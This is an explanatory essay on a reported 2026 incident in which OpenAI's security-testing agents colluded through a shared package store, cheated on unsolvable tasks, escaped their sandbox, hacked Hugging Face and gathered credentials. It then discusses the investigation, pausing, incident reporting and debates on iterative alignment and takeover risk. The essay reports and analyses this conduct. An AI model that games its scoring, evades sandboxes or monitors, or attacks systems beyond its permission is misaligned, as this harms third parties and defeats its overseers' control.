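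OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its security staff linked a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to OpenAI's own AI agents.

OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without the internet, but they could all reach a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

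Many agents had tasks they could not solve. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got the answers, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the software worked. The software did not check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

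OpenAI's technical report shows how many chances the company had to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden messages and internet use |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
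| 5–6 July | After the store crashes, OpenAI blocks the routes it knows about |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find new routes and start another message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A different alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

People at OpenAI had noticed the problem more than six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know how important the message board was. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests. Like the new switch checks on the Therac-25, the fixes were plausible but left the main cause in place. OpenAI was still giving very persistent agents impossible tasks and a way to communicate.

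When OpenAI closed one route, the agents looked for another, as an adaptive opponent would, although they were trying to pass a test rather than to defeat OpenAI's security staff.

LeCun called the incidents of 2026 "totally preventable", and OpenAI's later experiments partly support this. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight. OpenAI already had useful safeguards but had not applied them to these tests. That makes the break-in look like *Challenger* or Three Mile Island, where people also failed to act on a danger that somebody knew about.

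### Who investigated, and what they could ask

Two of the outside investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them. It gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them question its researchers.

But OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could remove confidential information from their report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. The agreement excluded three topics from the investigation: how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs would be effective. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

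The NTSB, by contrast, chooses its own questions, can demand evidence and names a probable cause. It took about a year to report on the collision near Washington. METR wants investigators of AI incidents to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

So far, only OpenAI has explained the cause in detail. It had trained the main model to persist and collaborate. During one of the training runs behind that model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and sent one another forbidden messages, and the training rewarded some of the cheating. This explanation is plausible, but no one has independently tested it.

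Even with full access, the investigators could not have read everything themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

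### Does the next model resemble the last?

AI companies release new models every few months and often change how they train them. A safeguard's good record may therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform with the next model. In the account of 20 July, the new model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox and found one. The sandbox had seemed secure partly because earlier models had given up without trying very hard to leave it. Boeing made a similar mistake when it connected an old sensor to new software on the 737 MAX.

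Some lessons do carry over. AI systems have exploited flaws in their scoring for at least a decade. In one well-known example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race instead circled to collect the same points repeatedly. Developers know to look for such cheating, although it has become far more complicated.

AI developers have plenty of exposure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone, so common failures can appear within days. But use may grow faster than developers can fix failures. If agents do ten times as much work next year, their failure rate must fall by 90% just to keep the number of failures the same. Leike reports that blackmail and similar behaviour by AI models fell to almost zero within a year, which suggests that this is possible for failures that people can recognise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less confident about the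 rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

### Who can stop a dangerous model?

OpenAI stopped all use of the main model within two weeks of the break-in. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. For the most serious alerts, staff must now halt the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

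Anthropic went further in one respect by slowing down without an accident. In November 2026 it delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

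These companies chose to stop and will decide when to start again, whereas Boeing had no choice when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it called for everyone to slow down. Competition also discourages restraint. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), companies might all prefer a slower pace, but any company that slows down alone may fall behind.

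Governments have some power to halt AI models. In June 2026, US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware. But export controls don't provide a regular procedure for deciding whether a model is unsafe or whether a repair is good enough. And no one can halt a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers. OpenAI expects freely available models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

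*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. But Amodei, who heads Anthropic, opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first.

### Do companies share what went wrong?

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If either company knew about its own incidents before July, telling OpenAI might have led it to take its early warning signs more seriously. Nuclear operators set up a system for sharing incident reports only after the Three Mile Island accident.

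AI developers now have to report some incidents to governments. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

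California's rule is too narrow to work like NASA's reporting system for pilots. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so they leave out near misses. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary. That may help officials spot trends, but an engineer at another company would learn little about what to fix.

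### Would the worst failure be survivable?

OpenAI and Hugging Face both recovered from the July break-in. Critics of learning from failure mostly accept that people can recover from today's accidents, but doubt that this will remain true.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that people will probably survive if they can see AI's problems and keep fixing them. So if AI does kill everyone, this process has probably broken down. Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on the ways that could happen.

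Learning from failure could break down if an AI became much more capable too suddenly for anyone to correct it, or if it deceived its developers. Wentworth thinks simpler breakdowns are more likely. A manager who pays programmers to reduce error messages will get programs that fail silently, and training a model on human approval could hide its faults in the same way. Short tests can also miss harms that appear slowly. Leaded petrol worked well in engines, but a short laboratory test could not have shown what it would do to people over decades.

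One critic replied that Wentworth had set up a false choice between a cycle that works and one that fails. Training can fix some faults and hide others, so better training might still prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that a model has 100 dangerous faults, and training removes 80 but only hides the other 20. If each fault has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of *n* faults does so is:

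1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that each fault causes a catastrophe | Risk with 100 faults | Risk with 20 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 63% | 18% |
| 20% | almost 100% | 99% |

Partial success helps a lot in the middle row but hardly at all in the last row. So the critic is right that the cycle can work to different degrees, but this doesn't show how much it will help with AI. Wentworth replied that cases like the middle row are rare and put the chance that relying on this cycle fails for AGI close to 100%, but nobody has measurements that could justify such confidence.

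The AI safety researcher Max Harms takes a less certain view in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms imagines a very careful team that starts with a mostly obedient AI and tries to make it fully correctable. The team could fail because of a sudden jump in ability (25%), deception (50%) or confusion about what it is aiming for (70%). If these risks are independent, the chance of success is:

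0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

The numbers are guesses, but they explain how Harms can call the plan reckless and still deny that it is certain to fail. Harms argues that a teacher can't see a student's understanding of algebra directly, but can get good evidence of it by asking enough varied questions. Wentworth replies that people who measure one thing to learn about another usually misunderstand how the two are connected. The disagreement is harder to settle for AI than for algebra, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test.

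### The last step

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that AI could kill everyone even if alignment is only as hard as building a steam engine. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam pumps had not needed. He is said to have crashed it into a wall, but he could try again. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle if any serious mistake would kill them.

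In Dickens's scenario, a company correctly aligns a model that is almost dangerous, then trains a much more powerful one. The old methods fail on the new model because of a problem that engineers could have fixed with a little more work, but the model passes their tests and escapes first. The argument depends on the difference between the two models being large enough that the old methods fail and people cannot recover from the mistake.

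Leike's plan is for developers to get help with that last step. They would build an AI that they can trust and that does alignment research about as well as people do. It would then work on the next stage, so developers would not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could make many attempts at building this AI, because a model at roughly human level should be easier to check and contain than a superintelligence. Dickens objects that the more of the research people hand over, the harder it becomes for them to tell whether it is any good.

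In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger supports the plan to have AI do the research but does not think it is enough. People will probably still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive, and they must align the AI researcher before they can rely on it. They also need to understand the hard problems well enough to judge its work. If companies are racing, the AI may not have time to finish.

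In late 2025 Hubinger thought people could still check models against a correct answer, an ability they will lose once a system becomes more capable than its overseers. Some transcripts were too long to read without help, but people could still understand what the models were doing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were in a similar position, although they had to trust an unreliable AI reader far more than they wanted to. If the AI researcher in Leike's plan were equally unreliable, or quietly did worse work than it could, people might approve a method that did not work.

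Hubinger suggests two ways to keep learning from failures. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, since a more capable model may be better at appearing to behave well without being better at hiding that activity. They can also deliberately build faults into a model and practise finding them. Such a model can fail safely, like a scale model of a bridge in a wind tunnel, but researchers must show that it fails in the same way as the AI models it stands in for.

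### What would change people's minds?

Evidence can help settle the dispute only where the two sides make different predictions. More years of safe chatbots would not settle it, because both sides expect developers to fix most of the faults in models that people can understand.

Some people have already lowered their estimates of the risk from AI. Hubinger once thought there was a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and lowered this to 1–5% after larger models showed no sign of it. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, Transformer reports.

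Hubinger was most worried about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which could reward them for gathering power and resources. Developers had hardly begun this kind of training in 2025. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's persistent agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles what Hubinger feared, but the agents discussed it openly in their written reasoning, so a monitor could have caught them, as Leike would expect.

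The same behaviour would be much stronger evidence against Leike's view if it happened with every safeguard running and the developer learned of it only from the victim. A fault that kept returning in new models after developers had apparently removed it would also be much stronger evidence, as would improvement on the usual tests but not on a measure kept out of training.

People who share Hubinger's doubts would have reason to be more optimistic if overseers could reliably find hidden faults in models more capable than themselves. To test this, one team could plant faults and another could search for them without knowing what they were. The test would be most convincing if the same methods also worked, without adjustment, on several stronger models. Dickens could still object that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. To answer that objection, developers would have to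 show they could contain a more powerful model and shut it down even after their tests had missed a fault.
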